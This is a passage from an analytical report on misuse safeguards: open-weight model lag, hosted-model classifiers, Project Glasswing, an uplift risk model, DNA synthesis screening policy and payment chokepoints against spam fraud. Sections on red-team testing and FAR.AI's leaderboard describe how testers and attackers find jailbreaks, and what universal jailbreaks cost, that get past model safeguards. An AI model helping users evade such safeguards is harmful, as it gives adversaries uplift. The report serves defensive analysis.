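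The most recent estimate of this lag, from October 2026, is six to seven months for cyber capabilities. It comes from *Open-weight models*, a collection of results from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI had found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The four-month figure came from 70 short tasks, and the seven-month figure came from a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI considers the simulation weaker evidence because it used few such simulations.

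Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged in general capability by an average of four months between January and May 2026, compared with about three months in October 2025. Whether the gap is closing therefore depends on the measure. Public tests may also understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put it at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on tests with secret questions.

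These estimates are averages over ordinary progress, and a sudden leap could take longer to copy. AISI declines to predict whether open-weight models will match the jump that two closed models made in April 2026. Open-weight models that do catch up are not expensive to use. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI estimates that the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost about $6 per task at the developers' list prices, compared with about $15 for Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model of comparable skill.

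It is therefore sensible to plan on closed-model safeguards holding on their own for roughly half a year, though the period could be considerably shorter or longer. Data filtering could extend it because its effects remain in the weights after release, but only if developers of open-weight models choose to use it.

### Controls around a hosted model

A provider that runs the model on its own computers can check every exchange. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, describes a typical arrangement at an imaginary company. One classifier examines each request and rejects and records those that look harmful. If the request gets through, the model may still refuse it, and a second classifier reads the request and the answer together before the user sees anything. A user who keeps making suspicious requests is suspended, then warned, and eventually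 loses the account. Staff review the worst cases and can report them to the authorities.

These controls depend on one another. A user who can retry a rejected request without penalty may eventually succeed, so each failed attempt risks a ban. A ban deters little if a new account takes a minute to open, so the company also checks identities. It pays outsiders who report weaknesses, and updates the model and the classifiers every 24 hours to address new ones.

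Restricted access withholds the model, or some of its abilities, from most people. It suits capabilities that are very useful to a small group of defenders but dangerous if widely available. Software security is an obvious candidate because finding a flaw takes the same skill whether the finder intends to repair it or exploit it.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding software flaws. It did not release the model to the public, but gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report Anthropic published in May, explained that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June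 (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October it merged the project with a scheme for vetted security professionals and created three tiers of access, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

After one month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

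Progress was slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself. By 22 May, it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws, and the maintainers had patched 75. A patch for a serious flaw took two weeks on average, but maintainers were receiving more reports than they could handle, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic concluded that verifying and repairing flaws, rather than finding them, now limited progress.

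Figures from November show the same bottleneck. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security company VulnCheck reported that Anthropic's public ledger of open-source findings contained 37,966 entries, only 217 of them marked as fixed. Over the previous two months, the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. The true number of fixes is probably higher than 217, since VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and the ledger excludes repairs that partners made to their own products. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a later tally of 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, with 629 (about one in eight) confirmed as patched.

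VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could equally mean that defenders reached the flaws first, or that attackers had easier options. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier criticises Anthropic for releasing too little detail to check its figures, and denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. If he is right about the other models, restricting access delayed attackers less than Anthropic believed, because they already had substitutes.

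Even on the favourable reading, the head start was short. Open-weight models might catch up around October or November 2026, six to seven months after April, although a leap of this size may take longer to copy. Defenders used part of that time well, particularly where a company could repair its own code. Volunteer projects had far more flaws waiting for attention than anyone could fix.

The case also shows a deployment-level safeguard and a downstream one working together. Restricted access loses its value when a comparable model becomes available elsewhere, but repairing a flaw gives lasting protection, including against attackers who don't use AI. Defenders who expect an early safeguard to expire can use the delay to build a lasting one downstream. The benefit depends on how much repair work people can do in that time, so funding maintainers may help more than extending the delay slightly.

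### The uplift model

Clymer and colleagues estimate risk from the time needed to evade safeguards. They imagine a company whose assistant could help novices cause one kind of large-scale harm. They define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and they count an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

The curve p(t) gives the chance that a novice succeeds after spending time t on an attempt. There is one curve for a world without the assistant (p_none), one for the assistant without safeguards (p_pre) and one for the assistant with safeguards (p_post). The probability distribution f(t) describes how long novices are willing to keep trying. Experts estimate p_none, f(t), the number of attempts per year (a) and the damage from a successful attempt (D). Capability tests help them estimate p_pre.

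The company measures the effect of its safeguards with a red team, a group of paid testers who try to get past them. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and the company records how many each tester gets answered and how long it takes. When a tester would have lost an account, the company tells them and adds a time penalty instead of banning them, because constant bans would disrupt the exercise. A separate test of the identity checks determines the length of the penalty. The result is E(r), the total time a user spends evading safeguards to get r requests answered. E(r) is a random variable because some people are luckier or more skilled than others.

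Without safeguards, a novice makes Q requests per unit of time, so r requests take r/Q. With safeguards they take E(r) longer, and the novice's chance of success at that point is unchanged:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Clymer and colleagues then average each curve over the time that novices are willing to spend:

R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

U = R_post − R_none

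U is the uplift that remains after safeguards. The formula for R_none in the paper's second equation uses p_pre, but under the paper's definitions it should use p_none. With p_pre, the subtraction would compare the assistant with and without safeguards, and the result would be negative for any safeguard that worked.

This formulation treats a safeguard as extra length on an arc. In the notation of the shortest-path version, r/Q is the original length cₖ and E(r) is the extra length dₖ. The distribution f(t) adds the point at which each adversary gives up, which the shortest-path version lacks.

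Suppose novices make 10 attempts a year, each causing 100 units of harm if it succeeds. Half of the novices spend 10 weeks on their attempt and half spend 30. Each week of work adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success without AI and 0.3 points with an AI assistant that has no safeguards. The average chance of success is 2% without AI and 6% with it, so the expected harm is 20 units a year without AI and 60 with it.

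If novices make five requests a week without a safeguard, and a safeguard adds a tenth of a week to each request, fifty requests take 15 weeks instead of 10. A novice therefore reaches a 3% chance of success after 15 weeks instead of 10. The table shows this safeguard and two stronger ones, assuming evasion time is fixed.

| Situation | Expected harm per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 | none |
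| Assistant without safeguards | 60 | 40 |
| Half a week of evasion per week of work | 40 | 20 |
| Two weeks of evasion per week of work | 20 | 0 |
| Five weeks of evasion per week of work | 10 by the formula | −10 by the formula |

The last row makes sense only if novices keep using an assistant that slows them down. A novice who noticed the slowdown would work without the assistant, and expected harm would stay at 20. The equations don't include this choice. An interdiction model would, because working without AI is another route.

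A safeguard's effect also depends on whether novices must spend time evading it once or on every request. A safeguard that took every novice six weeks to evade the first time, and no time after that, would leave expected harm at 42 units, almost the same as the first safeguard in the table. But it would cut the chance of success by 60% for novices who give up after 10 weeks and by only 20% for those who persist for 30, while the first safeguard cuts both groups' chances by a third. A company worried mainly about persistent adversaries should therefore prefer safeguards that take time to evade on every request.

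### What the uplift model assumes

The model rests on six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues say that some are false, but argue that a company can choose its numbers cautiously enough to compensate.

1. Novices can succeed only by spending at least the two weeks that qualify as an attempt.
2. The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time.
3. Attempts are independent of each other.
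4. AI affects risk only through the time an attempt takes.
5. Novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards, and just take longer.
6. Novices want a fixed number of answers per day and gain little from more.

The second assumption leaves out people who attempt something only because AI has made it look feasible, and people who never start because safeguards discourage them. A company can allow for the first group by assuming a high number of attempts.

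The fifth assumption, that novices stay with one company's assistant however long its safeguards delay them, is harder to correct from society's point of view. For the company it may be cautious, since it counts harm that novices would actually cause with someone else's model. But a government that added up the reductions in harm claimed by each company would overestimate the total benefit, because some of the adversaries one company stopped would succeed elsewhere.

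Clymer and colleagues also simulated a sudden failure of the safeguards caused by a universal jailbreak, a reusable method that makes the assistant as helpful as it would be without safeguards. Novices in the simulation start their attempts at random times. Risk starts to rise as soon as the jailbreak appears, but takes three months to cross the company's limit because novices need time to finish their attempts. The company in the example allows itself one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access, so it acts in time.

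The three-month figure comes from illustrative inputs. The simulation also assumes that the failure doesn't attract more attempts, and that a novice's further progress depends only on their progress so far and the assistant available. Outside this simulation too, a safeguard may fail without disaster if the harm takes a long time to carry out and the provider can still act. Neither condition is guaranteed. Clymer and colleagues say their approach would probably not work for harms that take only a few days, and a developer who has released the weights cannot withdraw the model.

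### When another model will answer

The assumption that users stay with one assistant looks weak given the results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which the research nonprofit FAR.AI published in July. FAR.AI tested four leading models with the same automated set of attacks and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a given field. It found such jailbreaks for two of the models for less than $300 each. It found none for the other two, and estimates that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

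The dollar figures measure the effort of searching with FAR.AI's own tools, not a market price. They are also based on an attacker who makes little effort, so a skilled one might spend less. The differences between models are more informative than the amounts, since all four were given the same tests.

A user whom one model refuses will probably try others, as FAR.AI points out, so the security of the whole group depends heavily on its weakest member. If all four models gave equally useful help, the adversary's cost would be the cost of defeating the weakest one. Doubling the cost of defeating the strongest model would not change this, but raising the cost of defeating the two weakest to $14,000 would increase the adversary's cost more than 46-fold. Each refusal gives a provider another chance to notice the adversary, but providers can act on this only if they keep records and share what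 they learn.

The weakest models should also be the easiest to improve. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found belongs to a known type with an existing defence, and it has proposed a minimum standard made up only of measures other developers already use. Such a standard would do more to prevent misuse than further work by the best-protected companies, at least until open-weight models become the easiest to misuse. After that, stronger safeguards on hosted models would restrict access only to capabilities that open-weight models don't yet have.

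### The limit set by risk without AI

Safeguards in and around AI models can remove only the harm that AI adds, so the expected harm cannot fall below R_none. If AI multiplies the original risk by m, the removable part is a share of

1 − 1/m

of the total. Perfect safeguards on every AI model would remove 20% of the risk if AI had raised it by a quarter (m = 1.25), half if AI had doubled it, and 90% if AI had made it ten times as large.

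By contrast, a downstream safeguard that every route has to pass halves the total risk if it halves everyone's chance of success, whatever the value of m. It would therefore reduce risk more than perfect AI safeguards only when m is below 2. In general, a downstream safeguard that removes a share s of the risk does better when m is less than 1/(1 − s). Real AI safeguards are imperfect, which raises this threshold, while gaps in downstream coverage lower it.

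A single company can remove an even smaller share of the risk, because its users can also turn to other AI models. That share shrinks towards zero as open-weight models match a given capability.

The uplift model assumes a fixed number of attempts, so it leaves out one exception. A provider that detects a serious plan and reports it may lead the police to someone who would have gone ahead without AI. Reporting can therefore reduce some of the original risk, whereas a refusal only sends the user elsewhere. How often this happens is unknown, and providers never see adversaries who run open-weight models on their own machines.

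The limit matters least for harms that novices could hardly ever cause without AI. For these harms, m may be very large, and AI safeguards can address almost all the risk. For a crime such as fraud, which was already common before language models, much of the risk is in R_none, and only measures outside the AI system can reduce it much.

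## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists can order DNA from a company instead of extracting it from a living organism. They send the sequence they need, and the company makes the molecule and ships it to them. Laboratories use such orders to develop vaccines, diagnostic tests and gene therapies. A few possible orders would be dangerous in the wrong hands, so many companies check the requested sequence and the customer's identity before shipping, a practice called synthesis screening. Like other downstream safeguards, it works the same way whether or not the customer had help from an AI model.

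Screening began as self-regulation. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) starts its history in 2002, when scientists made poliovirus chemically, showing that gene synthesis could be used for harm as well as good. In the mid-2000s, private organisations developed screening software that gene synthesis companies could use voluntarily. No US law yet requires companies to screen, but since November 2026 a federal policy has tied research funding to screening.

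### What a supplier checks

Sequence screening compares an order with a database of "sequences of concern", stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Under US rules from 2024, suppliers could use commercial, open-source or in-house software for this, according to a guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. They could also exempt sequences that met the definition but posed no known risk. Without such exemptions, a supplier would flag many legitimate orders, because dangerous organisms share much harmless DNA with ordinary ones.

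Customer screening checks whether the buyer is legitimate. The Center for Health Security divides this into checks on the person and the institution. The person should belong to a legitimate institution, need synthetic DNA for a legitimate purpose and raise no red flags. The institution should have proper legal standing and a reason to use the material, such as a mission in the life sciences.

Suppliers need to check both the sequence and the customer. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, so a database match is a reason to look harder at the customer, but not necessarily to refuse the order. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, guidance from the US health department, recommends that suppliers verify every recipient of a sequence of concern and that all parties keep records of the transfer. AI developers face the same difficulty with dual-use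 questions, where the right answer depends on who is asking, but a DNA supplier normally has a delivery address, a payment and an institution to help verify the customer.

Suppliers have also lacked an agreed definition of a dangerous sequence and have used different databases. They lose legitimate customers if they flag too many orders, but may ship something harmful if they flag too few. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, a group from industry and research, has classified more than 1.1 million sequences to give regulators a common standard they could adopt.

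### Why advocates call it a chokepoint

The fullest recent argument for concentrating on this step is *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, a strategy that the US think tank Institute for Progress (IFP) published in June 2026. Its authors work at Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds DNA security projects, including some that the strategy recommends. They know the field closely but have a stake in the conclusion.

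Building on earlier work at the research organisation RAND, they and their research partners spent several months assessing more than 200 other points where a defender might intervene, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets. They judged none as promising as synthetic DNA, for three reasons.

Synthetic DNA has few substitutes. Many other laboratory inputs matter only for a narrow class of threats, so an adversary who cannot get one can change plans. According to IFP, synthetic DNA comes before such choices and is needed on almost every route that involves engineering a pathogen.

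A DNA order also tells the supplier who the buyer is and what sequence they want, while a purchase of pipettes reveals almost nothing about the buyer's intentions. The supplier can therefore stop a few orders and leave the rest alone. In the terms of the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, this allows better targeting than most restrictions on an AI model.

The last reason to screen orders is that few companies can make gene-length DNA accurately, because it takes sophisticated chemistry and quality control. IFP counts roughly 200 suppliers worldwide, with 33% in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the European Union. That still leaves a defender many routes to block one at a time. But a law can reach every supplier in a country at once, so the number of governments that have to act matters more than the number of companies.

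These reasons are plausible, but the strategy reports only the outcome of the review, without scores for the other 200 points. Readers therefore can't tell how far behind the runner-up was, which a defender dividing a budget would want to know.

IFP presents screening as a way to gain time. Vaccines, protective equipment and other lasting defences take years to develop and distribute, and IFP expects AI to let more people do advanced biology before those defences are ready. A randomised trial that its authors helped to fund gave mixed evidence for this. In the trial, 153 novices did laboratory work for eight weeks, some of them with access to AI models from mid-2025. The models gave no substantial help with the full set of tasks, although the participants who had them did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks. Those models are now well over a year old, so the trial's overall null result is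 weak evidence about current ones.

### The coverage model

Coverage is the share of suppliers that screen. In 2025 the Sentinel Bio authors worked with Rocco Casagrande, a biosecurity specialist, to model how far risk falls as coverage rises. They used a Markov chain, which represents a process as a series of states with a fixed probability of moving from each one to the next. The adversary goes through these steps:

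1. Before placing any order, the adversary may be deterred, or the police may intervene.
2. The adversary chooses a supplier, and gets the material if the supplier does not screen or if its screening fails. Some adversaries can identify a supplier that does not screen, and others may pick one by chance.
3. A supplier that catches the order may report the adversary to the police.
4. An adversary who fails, but whom nobody has stopped or discouraged, can try again.

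According to IFP, low screening coverage gives almost no protection in this model. Raising coverage from 10% to 20% hardly affects a determined adversary, who still has a good chance of reaching a supplier that does not screen. Once coverage passes 50 to 60%, the benefit grows rapidly. IFP therefore sets a 2030 target of more than 80% of companies screening both orders and customers. It does not treat 80% as a threshold, since 75% would be much better than 30%, and 85% would be better still.

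The target of having 80% of suppliers screen orders comes with three others. Adversaries should not be able to tell easily which suppliers screen, legitimate customers should still get DNA cheaply and quickly, and 90% of suppliers should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% refers only to suppliers that screen, meeting both numerical targets exactly would mean that 72% of all suppliers (0.8 × 0.9) catch a dangerous order.

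The appendix sets out the steps but not the probabilities, and Sentinel Bio supplies the model itself on request. A simplified version with invented numbers is enough to show where the shape of the curve comes from. Let c be coverage and e the chance that a screening supplier catches a dangerous order. An adversary who picks a supplier at random then gets the material with probability

b = 1 − ce

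Let s be the chance that a failed attempt is the last one, because the adversary gives up or is arrested. Adding up the first attempt, the second and so on gives the chance of eventual success:

b / (b + (1 − b)s)

The table uses e = 0.9 and leaves out deterrence before the first order. In the last column, half of the adversaries know of a supplier that does not screen, if one exists.

| Coverage | One attempt only (s = 1) | Half of failures are final (s = 0.5) | Half of failures are final, half of adversaries know where to go |
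|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 82% | 90% | 95% |
| 40% | 64% | 78% | 89% |
| 60% | 46% | 63% | 82% |
| 80% | 28% | 44% | 72% |
| 100% | 10% | 18% | 18% |

If adversaries get only one attempt, each added point of coverage lowers their chance of success by the same amount. If they can try repeatedly, later points lower it more. In the middle column, the first 20 points of coverage lower the adversary's chance by 10 points and the last 20 lower it by 26. The claim that patchy coverage does little therefore follows from the structure of the model and does not depend on precise inputs. The figure of 50 to 60% is less well supported, because in this version the benefit grows steadily, without a sudden rise at any level of coverage. A sharper increase would have to come from something else, such as deterrence that strengthens as screening spreads.

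In the middle column, screening at 80% coverage removes 56% of the risk on this route. Perfect safeguards on every AI model would remove more only if AI had multiplied the original risk by more than about 2.3. In the last column, that threshold is only about 1.4.

### Partial coverage and the weakest link

The usual objection to partial coverage is that one supplier that does not screen orders undoes the screening done by all the others. This objection holds when the adversary is well informed, as interdiction models assume. In the earlier worked example, one supplier that did not screen removed two-thirds of the benefit of screening.

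IFP replies that the objection is only about orders that suppliers refuse. Screening also deters people from trying, and it produces reports and records that can lead the police to those who do. An adversary who cannot tell which suppliers screen risks an investigation with every order.

If s is zero in the formula, so that a failed order has no consequences, the adversary eventually succeeds unless screening is perfect everywhere. An adversary who knows where to find a gap in screening also succeeds, however small the gap. Partial coverage therefore helps only if adversaries do not know where the gaps are and failed orders have consequences for them. Those consequences depend on someone outside the supplier reading the report and acting on it. Refusing more orders without reporting them would leave s close to zero for a patient adversary.

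Both conditions are also likely to hold least well for the adversaries who matter most. A person skilled enough to complete the later steps is probably better informed than average and harder to discourage. Averaging over all adversaries, many of whom would have failed anyway, makes screening look more protective than it is against this group.

IFP supports its reply with the example of LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets the police track a stolen car. Theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, although fewer than 2% of cars had one. The comparison is a good argument for secrecy and reporting, but it seems to conflict with the finding that low coverage of DNA suppliers achieves almost nothing. One difference is that car thieves steal repeatedly. If each car has a 2% chance of containing a transmitter, a thief who takes 50 cars has a 64% chance of taking at least one with a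 transmitter. Someone who wants to cause a single catastrophe may need to succeed only once, and so risks detection far fewer times.

The weakest-link objection is therefore too strong as a general rule, but IFP's reply holds much better for some adversaries than for others. Partial coverage probably stops many people who are impulsive, poorly informed or afraid of arrest. Against a patient, well-informed adversary, however, closing the last gaps matters more than all the earlier progress.

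The 80% target also depends heavily on China. China, the United States and the EU together have 69% of suppliers, so even full compliance in all three would miss the target unless suppliers elsewhere also screened. The United States and the EU alone have 36%, well under the level at which IFP's model shows rapid improvement. If every supplier outside China screened and none inside it did, coverage would be 67%. Some leading Chinese suppliers do screen voluntarily, and the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the main voluntary body, has members in China as well as in the US, Europe and the UK. But IFP concludes that voluntary growth will not be enough. Companies that screen bear a cost that their competitors avoid, while everyone shares the benefit.

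### The US policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (NSTM-6). (Nucleic acids are DNA and RNA.) It replaces a 2024 framework that also applied to federally funded research but let suppliers vouch for their own screening. Independent tests later found that some companies that said they screened orders did not do it well enough.

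*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative a week after the policy came out, explains who must follow the policy. Anyone who receives federal money for the life sciences, directly or through another recipient, must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". The obligation falls on the buyer, but a supplier that wants to keep these customers has to meet the conditions for certification.

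An Adherent Supplier must send its orders through a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and test both screeners and suppliers with simulated orders. According to CITI Program's guide for research organisations, *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the health department will publish the list of Adherent Suppliers in coordination with the agriculture department.

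The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. Orders placed with a company go through its checks, but no supplier checks what a laboratory prints for itself. The 2024 framework dealt with the sale of these machines. The new policy moves the safeguard to each use by requiring the machine to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised. It allows limited offline use only under conditions that NIST has checked.

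NTI notes that compliance with the rules is tied to payment decisions under the False Claims Act, the main US law against defrauding the government. A violation can lead to an immediate loss of funding and up to five years of ineligibility for more. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to control purchasing centrally. The requirements take effect in phases and will be fully in force in October 2027.

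Much of this fits the coverage model. Verification should raise e, the chance that a screening supplier catches a dangerous order. Reporting should raise s, because verified screeners will send flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report concerns they cannot resolve. The public list works against these gains. IFP had warned in June that naming the suppliers that screen would make it easier to guess which do not. But funded buyers can hardly comply without such a list, and a company missing from it may still screen at least some orders. The list also reveals less as more suppliers join.

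### What the policy leaves to Congress and other countries

The policy's main limit is that it works through federal funding, so it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. It encourages screening of all orders but has no means of enforcing this. Suppliers with both federally and privately funded customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes they will. NTI points out that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to take on the cost. A future administration could also revise the policy, which calls for a review at least every four years.

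It is odd for a safeguard against misuse to cover only people with federal grants. They already work in institutions that know who they are, and they are probably not the most likely adversaries. The benefit to everyone else depends on how many suppliers respond by screening all their orders, which nobody yet knows.

Two bills in Congress would extend the duty to the whole market. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, sponsor S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. According to *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, the bill would require screening by every supplier that sells to US customers, backed by audits and adversarial testing. Its definitions, as reproduced by Congress Docket, also cover resellers and the makers of benchtop machines. Sponsors from both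 parties introduced the House bill, H.R. 10197, on 31 August, and it went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026).

Neither bill had become law when NTI reviewed them on 12 November. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Its preferred version would require the Commerce Department to issue binding rules within a year of enactment and review them every two years. Support for legislation is broad. Major US synthesis companies have endorsed legislation that covers the whole market, and GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that in June, life scientists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening. The signatories included OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

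Other governments are moving in the same direction. IFP reported in June 2026 that the EU's Biotech Act, which mostly loosens regulation, included synthesis screening as a central security provision. The UK had named mandatory screening as a priority in its biological security strategy, and New Zealand had introduced legislation. None of the three yet had a working mandate.

*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that conditions for access to the American market could make screening a global practice through economic incentives instead of diplomacy. IFP knows of at least one German supplier that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to remain eligible for US grants. This incentive is weaker for suppliers that sell mainly to their home market, and China has more suppliers than any other country.

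### One route among several

Some specialists welcome the policy but doubt that synthesis deserves so much attention. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*, gives several of their views. Drew Endy of Stanford University regards the change from voluntary to verified screening as real progress, but questions whether NIST will have the money to do so much work so quickly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University objects that the policy applies only in the United States and that replacing older benchtop machines remains voluntary. More broadly, she argues that biologists can modify DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch. She considers screening necessary but only one of many tools, and would put more resources into vaccines, hospital readiness and other preparations that help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate.

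Gronvall's objection is stronger in a network than in the coverage model. IFP's curve shows an adversary's chance of getting through a single route, mail-order DNA of gene length. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that another route to the same material succeeds 70% of the time. In the middle column of the table, screening lowers the adversary's chance by mail order to 70% when coverage is just over half, which is roughly where IFP expects the benefits of coverage to start growing fast. Beyond that point, more coverage has no effect on an adversary who can switch routes until defenders also safeguard the other route.

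The strategy accepts part of this. It recommends treating pathogen collections, contract research organisations and cloud laboratories (facilities that run experiments for remote customers) as further chokepoints, and acknowledges that a small risk would remain even at 80 or 90% coverage. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026), an update from the same team published the day after NSTM-6 appeared, goes further. It says recent technical advances have made gene-length screening "insufficient as a standalone safeguard". The team still expects to make screening work and is extending its efforts to cover the advances, but says it would give screening lower priority if it became much less robust than the team had hoped.

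Sentinel Bio has also started a programme on other physical chokepoints, beginning with biology services and materials, and plans to develop better ways to report signs of misuse to the police. The network argument supports a similar approach. As synthesis screening improves, safeguards on the alternative routes become more valuable because an adversary would turn to them. Reporting can help against a person who has tried several of these routes.

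## Controls on payments and money flows

Banks and card networks have the most power over people who want money. A fraudster who sends a thousand convincing messages gains nothing until a victim pays and the money reaches an account the fraudster can draw on. A DNA supplier, by contrast, can refuse a dangerous order whatever the customer's motive.

Fraudsters can repeat or replace most of the earlier steps cheaply, and AI makes some of them even cheaper. The payment step is harder to replace because it usually requires a bank or card network, which chooses its customers and can delay or refuse a transfer. If this step has the least capacity, it limits the income of the whole operation, as in the maximum-flow model, and sending more messages will not increase that income.

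### Measuring every link in the spam business

Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, in *Click Trajectories* (2011), looked for the bottleneck in one criminal business, the sale of medicines, replica luxury goods and pirated software through email spam. Their study remains the fullest published example of measuring a whole criminal chain to decide where to intervene. They collected nearly a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010 and used automated browsers to visit the sites. Most spammers only advertised, earning commission from the businesses that ran the online shops. The researchers traced the sites to 45 shop operators and brands, and recorded which company had registered each web address and which networks hosted the site.

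To find out which banks handled payments for goods advertised by spam, researchers attempted 120 purchases with prepaid Visa cards, of which 76 were authorised and 56 settled. The card issuer gave them the transaction records, which showed that the shops used only 13 banks. Three of those banks served more than 95% of the advertised goods, weighted by spam volume.

Levchenko and colleagues compared the links by what losing one would cost the spammer:

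damage to the business = cost of replacing the resource + income lost in the meantime

A defender would weigh this against the effort of intervening. They could not put exact figures on every term, but the links differed enough to be ranked.

| Link | Concentration in the data | Alternatives | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web address | One registrar handled almost 40% of addresses | About 900 accredited registrars | Easy, often under $1 per address |
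| Hosting | One provider hosted just over 10% of web servers | Thousands of providers | Cheap and available on demand |
| Payment | Three banks served over 95% of goods | Few banks accept such customers | Set-up fees and days or weeks of delay |

The largest registrar is a poor target despite the concentration of registrations there, because a spammer who loses a web address can buy another almost at once. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that spammers quickly evaded action by registrars. In the shortest-path version of interdiction, taking away an address adds minutes to the adversary's route, while closing a bank account adds weeks. Shipping was no better a target than hosting, since suppliers of the goods seemed plentiful.

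This evidence may understate how many banks spammers could have used, because a business under no pressure has little reason to use several. Levchenko and colleagues partly checked this by placing more orders over the next four months. Several shops changed banks, but only one new bank appeared. A better test would be to see what happened when somebody closed the accounts.

### What happened when brand owners went after the accounts

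In 2011 Visa tightened its rules on banks that served sellers of counterfeit goods, and brand owners began making test purchases and reporting the accounts that received the money. The card network could then require the bank to act or pay a fine. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 operators of online pharmacies and software shops through this period, completing 429 purchases over about two years and obtaining details of roughly 170 complaints.

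They identified 233 accounts that had dropped out of use, 48 of them after complaints, and checked where the operator's next payment went.

| Accounts that dropped out of use | Next payment at the same bank | Next payment at another bank | No further successful purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacies, no complaint (141) | 35% | 47% | 18% |
| Pharmacies, after a complaint (32) | 9% | 78% | 13% |
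| Software, no complaint (44) | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| Software, after a complaint (16) | 13% | 50% | 38% |

Complaints clearly pushed sellers out of their banks. They also seem to have ended much of the trade by software shops. The share of pharmacies where no later purchase succeeded was no higher after complaints than without them, so most pharmacies moved to other banks and carried on. The groups are small, and a failed purchase doesn't necessarily mean that a seller had closed, because sellers had learned to turn away customers they suspected of being investigators.

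The campaign against software sellers was more thorough than the one against pharmacies. One large manufacturer complained about every operator and targeted each new account as it opened, so any bank that accepted one of these operators could expect trouble within weeks. Operators announced closures, and one underground forum participant wrote that "the sun is setting" on the business. Pharmacies were more numerous and more profitable, and complaints covered them less completely.

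Even a seller who finds another bank loses money. Banks that accept high-risk sellers commonly hold back 10% of revenue for 90 to 180 days in case customers demand refunds, and a seller that loses its account may forfeit all the money held. A seller with sales of $1 million a month could lose $300,000 to $600,000. The test purchase that starts the process costs a few tens of dollars, and few safeguards cost the defender so little compared with what they cost the adversary.

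Sellers responded by vetting their customers more closely, dropping the brands whose owners complained, and trying riskier or less familiar ways to take payment. These changes also reduced their sales. After one pharmacy operator introduced an identity check, a person who advertised for the operator reported that only about 10% of orders were going through.

McCoy and colleagues counted 30 banks, compared with 13 in the earlier study. Part of the increase reflects a longer study period and more purchases, but it also suggests that sellers had more alternatives than the first count implied. Payment was still the best place to intervene, but intervention worked only when the pressure was continual. McCoy and colleagues conclude that closing accounts sporadically only raises the sellers' costs.

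### How much fraud involves AI

Shops that advertise through spam sell goods, which may be counterfeit, to customers who pay by card. But in much of today's costliest fraud, criminals persuade victims to send money themselves, and this is the kind of fraud a fluent language model or a cloned voice could help with most.

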